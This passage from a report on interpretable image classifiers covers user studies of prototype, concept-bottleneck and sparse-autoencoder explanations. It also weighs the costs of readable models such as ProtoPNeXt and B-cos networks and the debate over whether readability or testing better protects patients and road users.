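With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, by 18 to 20 points for BagNet and ProtoPNet but only 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. Someone who ignored the explanations and usually answered "right" would believe both about equally often. BagNet and ProtoPNet, two of the readable networks, therefore gave people some help in spotting errors, though not much.

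In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's own answer was right, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The researchers did not test ProtoPNet or ProtoTree on cases where the network was wrong.

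BagNet's results show that a simple calculation can still be hard for people to follow. BagNet picks the species whose evidence map has the highest total, which is the one with the most red. When Kim and colleagues asked people which species BagNet had picked, people answered correctly only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading species looked too similar to tell apart. Printing the four totals would have shown which species BagNet had picked, but not whether it was right.

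For the prototype networks, participants rated how similar each patch was to its prototype. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. This suggests that the mismatch Hoffmann and colleagues found on altered images also occurs on ordinary photographs.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how these networks reach an answer. The criticism is fair, since the scores and their weighted sum are the part of ProtoPNet that people can read. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations after pilot studies. A full ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed the pilot participants, so the main study asked people to make only the last two decisions.

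Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people want explanations more when misplaced trust would be more dangerous.

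### Later tests of prototypes and concepts

Newer prototype methods have not clearly stopped people from trusting wrong answers. In *EPIC* (2025), which explains pretrained networks through prototypes, participants rejected only 45% of wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29% on CUB-200. *InfoDisent* (2024) reports that its users were significantly less overconfident than random guessing would imply, but on bird images they did only about as well as ProtoPNet's users.

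The results for concept bottlenecks are more encouraging. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts, such as "striped chest", and was right on 80% of the photographs. People were right 73% of the time without help, 79% with the model's prediction, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could change the concepts and see the new prediction. The last two groups did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than those who saw only the prediction.

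About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The others reached 86%, significantly better than the group that saw only the prediction. They may have been more motivated, but they used the feature sensibly. Across the whole group, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right.

The researchers ran the same test with 363 other people and a model that detects fraudulent emails. Its concepts, such as "time pressure", are more open to interpretation. Changing the concepts didn't make people more accurate, but seeing them helped people resist the model's mistakes. On emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction.

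The bird test was close to a best case because Bogani and colleagues checked the concept labels by hand and chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. The usual CUB-200 labels include attributes that the photograph doesn't show. In both tests, people who had changed concepts were also less likely than the prediction-only group to say that the model could outperform a novice. The researchers treat this as a possible drawback, but the model is wrong one time in five, so some doubt is reasonable.

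Tests with the professionals who would use such models are still small. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied ten sonographers who used a prototype model to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The researchers emphasise how much the sonographers differed in their trust, reliance and performance.

### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

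These studies all tested explanations of a model's answers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can understand the features inside a backbone, which most readable designs leave opaque. It compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which engineers pretrain on broad data and reuse for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

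ViT-B describes each patch of an image with 768 numbers, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks detect more features than they have numbers, so they store each feature as a direction, a particular combination of the numbers. For example, a backbone with two numbers per patch could store "fur" as (1, 0), "wheel" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "beak" as (−0.5, −0.87). A wheel of strength 2 then gives (−1, 1.74), and a beak of the same strength gives (−1, −1.74). The first number is −1 in both cases, so you can't tell from it alone whether the patch shows a wheel or a beak.

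A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the original directions. The type used in this study works in three steps.

1. It computes a score for each of many possible features as a weighted sum of the patch's numbers. If it has learned the three directions above, the patch with the wheel scores about −1 for "fur", 2 for "wheel" and −1 for "beak".
2. It keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps one, only "wheel" remains.
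3. It multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Here, 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) gives (−1, 1.74), the numbers it started with.

Training adjusts the weights and directions so that the rebuilt numbers match the originals as closely as possible. Since the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to stand for one thing. People must name the features afterwards, with labels such as "fur" and "wheel". For ViT-B and the foundation models, the researchers' autoencoders had 7,680 features and kept 38 for each patch.

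This post-hoc method doesn't turn the backbone into a clear-box model. The rebuilt numbers captured only 71% to 90% of the variation in the originals. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, 50% to 84% of the features had a reasonably close match in it, depending on the model. Limiting the analysis to those features changed each model's score on the click task by at most 3.3 points out of 100, so this instability had little effect on the comparison.

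### Pointing at features and describing them

Earlier studies showed people images that strongly activated a unit in a network and others that barely did, then asked which of two new images would also activate it. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this test. When they replaced the strongly activating images with middling ones that carried almost no information, people should have scored 50% but scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples. The ResNet had beaten that transformer by 83% to 80% in an earlier study, but the lead disappears when each score is compared with these baselines.

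In the new tests, participants cannot find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. The researchers took 559 varied ImageNet images and, for each image, chose the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates it and nine real photographs that do the same, with heatmaps showing where the feature is active. In the click task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the description task, they wrote what they thought the feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

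The click score depends on how hot the heatmap is at the chosen point:

score = 0.5 − 0.5 × (m − p) / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Here p is the share of the map that is no hotter than the chosen point, and m is the share that is no hotter than the map's average. If m is 0.7, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.75. A click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the picture.

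The table shows median click scores multiplied by 100. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the feature's images, as scored by CLIP. Unrelated descriptions would score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
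| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size, on all three measures of understanding, but how far below depends on which method produced the heatmaps. Rescoring the same clicks with heatmaps from another method cut ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from more than six points to less than two (73.8 against 72.4). DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind, so the evidence that people find their features harder to understand is stronger than the evidence for the same claim about foundation models in general.

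People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. A survey of only how well people thought they understood each model would have ranked it first. This is a concern for readable designs built on DINOv2, such as DisParQ, but DisParQ's own user study was more encouraging.

### Does a more capable model have to be harder to understand?

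Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people understood a model's features and how well the model performed. When understanding was measured by click scores, the correlation was −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with accuracy at outlining objects, and 0.12 with performance on a test of which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

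With only six models, however, the study could have missed a real trade-off. Even the strong correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and accuracy at outlining objects was not statistically significant. DINOv3 is better evidence against a strict trade-off, because it is one of the most capable of the six and people understood its features about as well as those of ViT-S.

Two other properties did go with better understanding. One was how concentrated a feature's activity was in a small area, which correlated at 0.91 with click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. A feature active only on a wheel is easier for people to point to than one spread over half the scene. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such local features. The other property was whether a model's broad similarity judgements matched people's, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement on fine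 distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, made no clear difference. Both findings suggest ways to train backbones that people can understand better, but nobody has yet shown that changing either property improves understanding.

### Comparing models instead of methods

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that research on explaining computer vision has focused too much on comparing methods. Researchers have many ways to draw heatmaps or extract concepts, but they have rarely asked which models people can understand, or whether newer models are easier to understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre want researchers to compare what different models represent and to test whether independent evaluators can understand them. They argue that human understanding "can only be measured, not inferred", and that experts who already know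 what they expect to find are not a good substitute for independent evaluators.

Comparisons like these would help an engineer choose a backbone, since two models with similar accuracy on ImageNet can differ a lot in how well people understand their features. But to measure a model's interpretability, researchers need some method of showing people what is inside it, and changing only the heatmap removed most of ViT-B's lead over DINOv3. A fair comparison would need to use the same method for all models, then repeat the test with a different method.

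## How much labour, data and computing does a clear-box model take?

Most readable vision models need more labour, data or computing than an ordinary network. A concept bottleneck needs labels for its concepts, a prototype network needs careful tuning, and a B-cos network needs more computing. Researchers have measured the computing fairly well but have published little about the labour, so most figures for it are estimates.

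### Labelling concepts by hand

Each of the 11,788 photographs in CUB-200 has labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes, or 3,677,856 labels in total. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as bill shape and wing colour, so asking one question per group for each photograph would take about 330,000 questions. If each question took ten seconds and workers earned $15 an hour (both assumptions), one pass would take about 917 hours and cost about $13,800. Asking three people every question, to catch mistakes, would triple the hours and the cost.

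Koh and colleagues found a much less laborious way to reduce the noise. They kept 112 attributes and gave every photograph of a species the same values, so their 1.3 million labels represent only 22,400 separate decisions (200 species × 112 attributes). At ten seconds each, someone with a good field guide could make them in about 62 hours. But such labels often describe parts that the photograph doesn't show, so a team that wants the concept scores to describe the photograph has to label each photograph separately.

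Someone must also choose the concepts, and MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) notes that human experts usually do this in advance. In medicine, experts may have to do the labelling too. The knee X-rays in Koh and colleagues' study already had grades for ten features. A hospital that had to grade the same 36,369 images itself would need 363,690 grades, which would take a radiologist about 1,000 hours at ten seconds per grade.

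Prototype networks avoid most of this work. The mammography network needed a radiologist to correct it, but it used marks on only 30 images. B-cos networks need no concept labels. With both kinds of network, however, people have to work out what the patches or highlighted pixels mean, so some of the labour moves from building the model to using it.

### Labels from software and language models

For CW-Net, the system that explains a car's planner, the researchers used 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News. Labelling them by hand at ten seconds per example would have taken about 180 years of full-time work.

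The 130 million examples may have come from only about 920,000 different scenes. In the 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues counted each of a scene's 141 candidate paths as a separate example, and the 130 million may have been counted the same way. MIT News doesn't report whether people or software assigned the labels, but software seems likely. The planner receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so a short program could label a scene "approaching stopped vehicle". Labelling would then take little work, but only because an opaque perception system had already found the vehicle.

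Finding objects in the raw data is the expensive part. Motional, the company whose car carried CW-Net, describes hand labelling of camera images and laser scans as painstaking, slow and "very cost-inefficient". Its nuScenes dataset has 1.4 million hand-labelled objects for five hours of driving. Motional argues that a car able to drive on any road in the world will require small hand-labelled datasets combined with vast automatically labelled ones.

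Language models can now draft labels for concepts as well as objects. *Semantic VLM Dataset for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He and Shi, 2025) describes using GPT-4o to help label 5,192 driving images, with people checking the results. Each image is labelled in 28 categories, such as the weather, the shape of the road and the behaviour of other vehicles, with more than 350 possible values in all. At ten seconds per category, labelling these images by hand would take about 400 hours. Checking drafts should be quicker, but the time saved depends on how often they are wrong.

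The "label-free" concept models go further and use no hand-made concept labels. This removes almost all the labelling work, but the errors can be serious. The best automatic names for DisParQ's parts identified the right part only 32% of the time, and reviewers edited 46% of CausalDriveBench's AI-drafted diagrams. These figures suggest that a team should budget for people to check the labels, though they don't establish a general error rate.

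### Tuning a prototype network

In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) ask why engineers still choose black boxes if prototype networks can be as accurate and easier to inspect. They propose that a major reason is that prototype networks are hard to train, because nobody knows which of the many published variations help. The researchers, who include Rudin, have built many such networks, so their view deserves some weight. But they didn't survey engineers, who might also choose black boxes because they doubt the explanations that prototype networks give.

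Much of the difficulty comes from hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training. For a prototype network, they choose the usual ones, such as how fast to adjust the weights, as well as the number of prototypes per class and the penalties that keep each prototype close to its own class and away from others. Good values for one dataset may be poor for another. Published comparisons can also be misleading, since a new method may perform better only because its designers tuned it more carefully.

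Willard and colleagues built ProtoPNeXt, a software framework for combining different backbones, prototype layers and final layers. It tunes the settings by Bayesian optimisation. After each training run, it updates a quick-to-compute statistical model of how the settings affect the result, then uses that model to choose which settings to try next.

The researchers gave each configuration 12 computing days, training four models at a time for three calendar days. They tested three kinds of prototype layer on six backbones, for a total of 18 configurations and 216 computing days. A team with one dataset and one backbone would need only part of this, but more than a single training run.

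The most useful change, and one of the simplest, was to how the model compares a patch's features with a prototype. The original ProtoPNet measures the distance between them. ProtoPNeXt can instead use the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart, but their cosine is 1, a perfect match, because they point in the same direction.

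On all six backbones, a cosine network with the first settings tried was more accurate than the best distance-based network found with the full budget of 288 GPU-hours (12 days of work by one graphics processor). The cosine version of ProtoPNet stopped improving much after less than 50 GPU-hours on two backbones and less than 100 on the others, so a team that starts with cosine similarity could probably stop much sooner.

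The table shows accuracy on CUB-200 photographs not cropped to the bird. Deformable ProtoPNet is a newer design whose prototypes have several parts that can shift position.

| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Original ProtoPNet | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 76.8% | 86.4% |
| ProtoPNeXt, chosen on validation images | 74.4% | 86.4% |
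| ProtoPNeXt, chosen on test images | 75.3% | 87.0% |

With ResNet-50, tuning and cosine similarity were enough for the simpler design to match Deformable ProtoPNet. The researchers' record of 87.0% is less convincing because they picked the model that did best on the test images. They included it for comparison with earlier papers that had no separate validation images. With ResNet-34, the tuned network still did worse than both Deformable ProtoPNet and the ordinary network. The paper prints conflicting figures for the other four backbones, so the ResNet results are the safest to use.

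The choice of backbone can matter more than the tuning. The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and the other backbones on ImageNet. In a second test, on dog breeds, each configuration got six computing days. ProtoPNeXt reached 85.4% with DenseNet-161, an ImageNet backbone, but only 66.8% with the ResNet-50. ImageNet contains many dogs, which probably explains much of the difference.

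Willard and colleagues also tuned the networks for readability. They scored each network's prototypes on three properties and averaged the results:

- *Sparsity* is higher when the network has fewer prototypes. For single-patch prototypes, the formula reduces to the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes.
- *Consistency* is higher when a prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird.
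- *Stability* is higher when random noise in the image changes the match less.

ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for each of 200 species would have a sparsity (species divided by prototypes) of 200 / 2,000 = 0.10. One tuned network had 253 prototypes, which gives 0.79. The program chose settings that maximised accuracy multiplied by the average prototype score. With ResNet-50, this raised the prototype score from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 86.2%. Across six configurations, the score rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points.

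This is good evidence that readability doesn't always require more computing, since both kinds of tuning had the same limit. But the score doesn't measure whether people understand the prototypes, and the researchers acknowledge that it covers only some desirable properties. The tuned network has fewer and more consistent patches for people to examine, but the backbone that determines which patches match is still opaque.

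### The extra computing in a B-cos network

A B-cos network has to rescale its weights and calculate how well they match the input at every layer. Böhle and colleagues found that both training and using these networks took up to 60% longer than for ordinary networks of the same size. They expected better software to reduce the extra time considerably.

Training takes extra time only once, but using the network takes extra time for every image. If an ordinary network took 30 milliseconds to process a camera frame, a B-cos version could take up to 48. That hardly matters for a hospital scan, but a car receiving 30 frames a second has only about 33 milliseconds to process each one.

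Training may also need to run longer. A B-cos DenseNet-121 scored 73.3% on ImageNet after 100 epochs (passes through the training images), while the ordinary version scored 74.4%. Böhle and colleagues closed the gap with 200 epochs and some other changes to the training. In the worst case, twice as many epochs, each needing 1.6 times the computing, would take 3.2 times the computing of an ordinary 100-epoch run.

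### Converting a finished network

Training a large general-purpose network can cost millions of dollars, so most teams cannot afford to train one again from scratch. Arya and colleagues developed B-cosification, a three-step conversion that reuses a trained network's weights.

1. It changes the first layer to accept six numbers for each pixel instead of three, because B-cos networks use each colour and its inverse. It replaces each weight w with w/2 for the colour and −w/2 for the inverse.
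2. It removes the biases and raises B, the power of the cosine, from 1 to 2.
3. It trains the network for up to 90 more epochs.

The first step doesn't change the network's output, because the usual rescaling of the input gives a colour and its inverse values of the same size but opposite signs. If the rescaled red value is 0.8 and its weight is 3, the converted layer computes 1.5 × 0.8 + (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 2.4, the same as 3 × 0.8. The second step does change the output, so the network has to recover its accuracy in the third.

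The table gives ImageNet accuracies. The speed-up is 90 epochs divided by the number of epochs the converted network needed to match a B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50, longer original training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0 |
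| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0 |
| Large vision transformer | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 1.4 |
| Medium transformer, convolutional layers first | 76.8% | 77.1% | 76.7% | None |
| Large transformer, convolutional layers first | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | None |

Arya and colleagues report an average speed-up of 5.2 times. This average leaves out the two networks that never caught up and gives a lot of weight to those that caught up after only ten epochs. The ten networks that caught up needed 288 epochs in total instead of 900, so converting all ten would save about two thirds of the epochs, a speed-up of 3.1 times.

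The ninefold speed-up for the second ResNet-50 is relative to a B-cos network with standard training, which scored 75.9%. The converted network passed that score quickly, but it did not match the 79.5% that a B-cos ResNet-50 has reached when trained from scratch for longer.

Five of the 12 converted networks were more accurate than the originals, but the converted networks had received 90 extra epochs of training. When the researchers gave the originals the same extra training, only two converted networks remained ahead, and the smallest converted transformer was 2.8 points behind. Conversion therefore usually reduces accuracy slightly, though much less than training a small B-cos transformer from scratch does.

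Conversion saved no time on the medium and large transformers with convolutional layers, and little on the large one without them. This is a concern because large networks take the most computing to train from scratch. The conversion recipe may be the cause. In another test, the researchers fixed the length of the weights at 1, as the original B-cos networks do, and the medium transformer with convolutional layers reached 78.3%, beating the version trained from scratch and saving time. They did not report this test for the large version.

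Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, the image-text model, with a ResNet-50 backbone. They tested how well it could classify images given only the names of the classes. Conversion with ImageNet photographs lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 60% to 59%, but its accuracy on traffic signs fell from 35% to 21%. Conversion with about three million captioned pictures kept traffic-sign accuracy at 32% but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 52%. A team converting such a model needs suitable images as well as computing time, or the model may lose the abilities the team wanted.

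A typical run took one or two days on four GPUs, or eight for transformers. Converting CLIP with captioned pictures could take 28 days. These figures are for a recipe that already works. The researchers carried out about 500 runs to develop it, which comes to roughly 2,600 to 5,200 GPU-days at their stated rates, excluding the longest CLIP runs.

After conversion, people can see how much each pixel contributed to an image's score, but they still have to work out what the network's features mean.

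### A much larger cost in language models

OpenAI has reported a far greater computing overhead for networks whose connections people can trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes small language models trained with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. This let people isolate the few connections a model used for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. The researchers estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability.

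These models process text, so that multiple may not apply to images. The comparison with B-cos is still useful because B-cos shows how the pixels add up to a score, with at most 60% overhead, while weight sparsity exposes the individual steps of a calculation.

### The missing figures for people's time

Neither Willard and colleagues nor Arya and colleagues report how many hours they worked. The papers on ProtoPNeXt and CW-Net each have nine authors, and the one on B-cosification has four, but nobody can calculate the engineering labour from these counts because an author may have contributed a week or a year.

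The software work can be substantial. Deformable ProtoPNet needed custom low-level code, which the ProtoPNeXt team replaced with standard functions. They also rewrote the training program to avoid unnecessary calculations and built automated tests to catch mistakes when new features are added. A later team can reuse published code, so it should need less work than the inventors did, but nobody has published a figure for how much less.

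### A budget for a small project

Suppose a city wants to sort 5,000 photographs of road damage into ten types, using a concept bottleneck with 20 concepts such as "standing water" and "exposed gravel". It could train its own backbone or download one and leave it unchanged. Five thousand photographs are too few to train a good backbone, so if the city trained its own, it would first train it on ImageNet.

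This budget assumes that two people label every photograph, taking five seconds per label. It also assumes hourly rates of $20 for labellers, $100 for experts and engineers, and $2 for a GPU.

| Item | Built anew | Pretrained backbone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses concepts and settles disputed labels, 60 hours | $6,000 | $6,000 | Assumed |
| Concept labels, 278 hours | $5,560 | $5,560 | Calculated from the assumed speed |
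| Damage-type labels, 14 hours | $280 | $280 | Calculated from the assumed speed |
| Backbone training, 5 runs of 6 GPU-days | $1,440 | $0 | Run length based on B-cosification, number of runs assumed |
| Tuning, 12 GPU-days | $580 | $580 | Borrowed from ProtoPNeXt |
| Engineering, 480 or 160 hours | $48,000 | $16,000 | Assumed |
| Total | $61,860 | $28,420 | |

The pretrained backbone cuts the total by more than half, almost entirely by saving engineers' time. Computing accounts for only 2% to 3% of the total with or without the backbone, so even a large error in the GPU estimates would barely change it. The total depends much more on the engineering estimate, which has the least evidence behind it.

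A black-box classifier on the same backbone would not need the concept labels or most of the expert's work, so the concepts add up to $11,560 before any extra engineering. If the photographs were medical scans and doctors labelled the concepts at $150 an hour, those labels would cost about $41,700, and the total for the pretrained version would rise to about $64,500.

For either price, the city would get readable concept scores and a final layer that shows how those scores lead to the answer, but the backbone would remain opaque. Converting a downloaded backbone with B-cosification would let people trace each concept score back to the pixels. This would cost another $190 to $380 in computing for each run, plus the engineers' time.

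## Is the effort justified at the start of a project?

A team that pays for readability at the outset, as the city in the road-damage example would, hopes to get the money back through fewer harmful failures, faster debugging and easier approval by regulators. The spending is worthwhile if

C + E < q × H + D + A

- C is the extra cost of building a readable model.
- E is the expected harm from any accuracy the model loses by being readable.
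- q is the chance that readability exposes a serious fault that would otherwise have reached users.
- H is the harm that fault would have done.
- D is the value of the debugging time saved.
- A is the saving on approval.

Researchers have measured parts of C and the accuracy losses on some tasks, but nobody has published an estimate of q, so any answer is partly a guess.

### A hospital product and a research prototype

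The numbers in the table are invented. A company is building a network to read chest X-rays in hospitals, and a research group is building one to test an idea for three months.

| | Hospital image reader | Research prototype |
|---|---|---|
| C, extra building cost | $150,000 | $12,000 |
| E, harm from lost accuracy | $250,000 | $0 |
| q × H, failures avoided | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 |
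| D, debugging saved at $100 an hour | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| A, approval made easier | $20,000 | $0 |
| Costs against benefits | $400,000 against $550,000 | $12,000 against $5,000 |

The company expects hospitals to use its network on 100,000 scans, 1,000 of which show disease. If the readable version's detection rate is half a percentage point lower, it misses five more patients, which costs $250,000 at $50,000 each. The 5% for q is the product of three guesses: a 20% chance that the network has a serious hidden fault, a 50% chance that ordinary testing misses it, and a 50% chance that someone who reads the model then notices it.

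On these numbers, the company should pay for readability and the research group shouldn't. But the company's result could easily change. If the readable version detected a full percentage point fewer of the diseased scans, E would double and the costs would exceed the benefits. They would also exceed the benefits if q fell below 3.5%, which is plausible. People in the HIVE study believed more than half of the wrong predictions they saw, and the explanations from prototype networks that relied on JPEG traces didn't reveal that reliance.

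### Faults found late, and who pays for them

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed or overly complicated model. She also thinks readability can raise accuracy, which would make E negative. When her team predicted failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements. The power grid data were mostly records with meaningful entries, which engineers can correct more easily than pixels. The mammography network is a closer precedent for perception tasks. Its designers saw it matching irrelevant tissue and corrected it.

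Rudin's medical example is a network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease without being a sign of it. The network could perform much worse at a hospital with different equipment. However, Rudin writes that even an explained black box would have exposed this fault, so the example is a reason to inspect a network by some method, but only a weak reason to build a clear-box one.

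Rudin's argument about incentives is stronger. A company that sells predictions from a secret model may lose its income if a simple public formula does as well, and the company doesn't necessarily bear the consequences of individual mistakes. A prisoner could serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated risk score while the company that designed the score loses nothing. She compares this to the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

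In the hospital example, this could change the decision. If the company bears only a tenth of any harm to patients, its own costs are $175,000 ($150,000 + $25,000) and its benefits are $100,000 ($50,000 + $30,000 + $20,000). It would then choose the black box, although the readable model is better for everyone taken together.

Rudin proposes two rules. The first would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She acknowledges that the first rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from useful work.

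In a statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin intends the ban for problems with tabular data and uncertain outcomes, such as bail and loan decisions. She grants that problems with raw data "benefit from very complex models", though she also recommends prototype networks for medical images and self-driving cars. For perception tasks, the reporting rule seems better than the ban because it would produce the missing accuracy comparisons without assuming their results.

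### Testing instead of understanding

Doctors often accept a treatment because it works, before anyone knows why. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used this to argue against requiring readable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

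London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice". In the inequality, E is the patients whose disease goes undetected, and supporters of readable models tend to leave them out. He doesn't think hospitals should trust a network on a good score alone, so he wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate. He also wants trials that compare it with standard care, and repeated checks as clinical practice changes.

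One of London's examples also shows what testing can miss. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use its predictions to decide who needs that care. But someone has to know about the pattern to avoid that mistake, and a test on the hospitals' past records would have counted the low-risk predictions as correct.

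Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also put testing first, mainly because they think explanations work badly. They argue that current methods are unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation, including on data from elsewhere, protects patients more directly. In a 2020 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi described experiments in which experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from an AI. The advice still influenced them as much as it influenced novices, who trusted it more. She would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it learned from different kinds of patients, and keep explanations for people who audit the model.

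This criticism applies mostly to post-hoc explanations, which Rudin also distrusts. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) oppose a legal duty to explain medical black boxes for a similar reason, because companies would in practice meet it with post-hoc methods. The main disagreement is over what to do instead of explaining black boxes this way, with Rudin wanting to replace them and Ghassemi and colleagues wanting to test them more rigorously.

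Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between explainable models and clinical trials a "false dichotomy" because hospitals can demand both. Trials are slow and expensive, so it helps if developers can discard a medically implausible model before one begins. They also reject the comparison of AI with drugs such as aspirin, which anyone can take. They compare it instead to an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to understand how it can go wrong. They add that trials often fail to reflect ordinary practice and can quickly become outdated. That problem may be worse for software than for drugs, since a company can retrain a network after its trial.

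But Cinà and colleagues concede that when a map highlights a kidney in an image, a doctor can't know whether the network has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Their defence works better for health records, where an explanation can cite a patient's glucose level. Concept and prototype networks only partly avoid the problem with images, because their backbones are still opaque.

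### Waymo's record and the closed lanes

The robotaxi company Waymo provides the best evidence that a perception system can earn trust without being readable, because it defends its safety with crash counts. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), an outside study by the US motor insurers' research institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles.

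Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars did over the full distance. A rule keeping those cars off the road until people could read their software would have prevented much of that benefit. This is London's argument applied on a large scale, and anyone arguing for clear-box driving has to answer it.

Waymo's cars had a serious fault despite that average. In May 2026, after some of them had driven into freeway construction zones, the company paused its freeway service nationwide and made corrections. It began restoring the service in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*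 that the resulting recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles.

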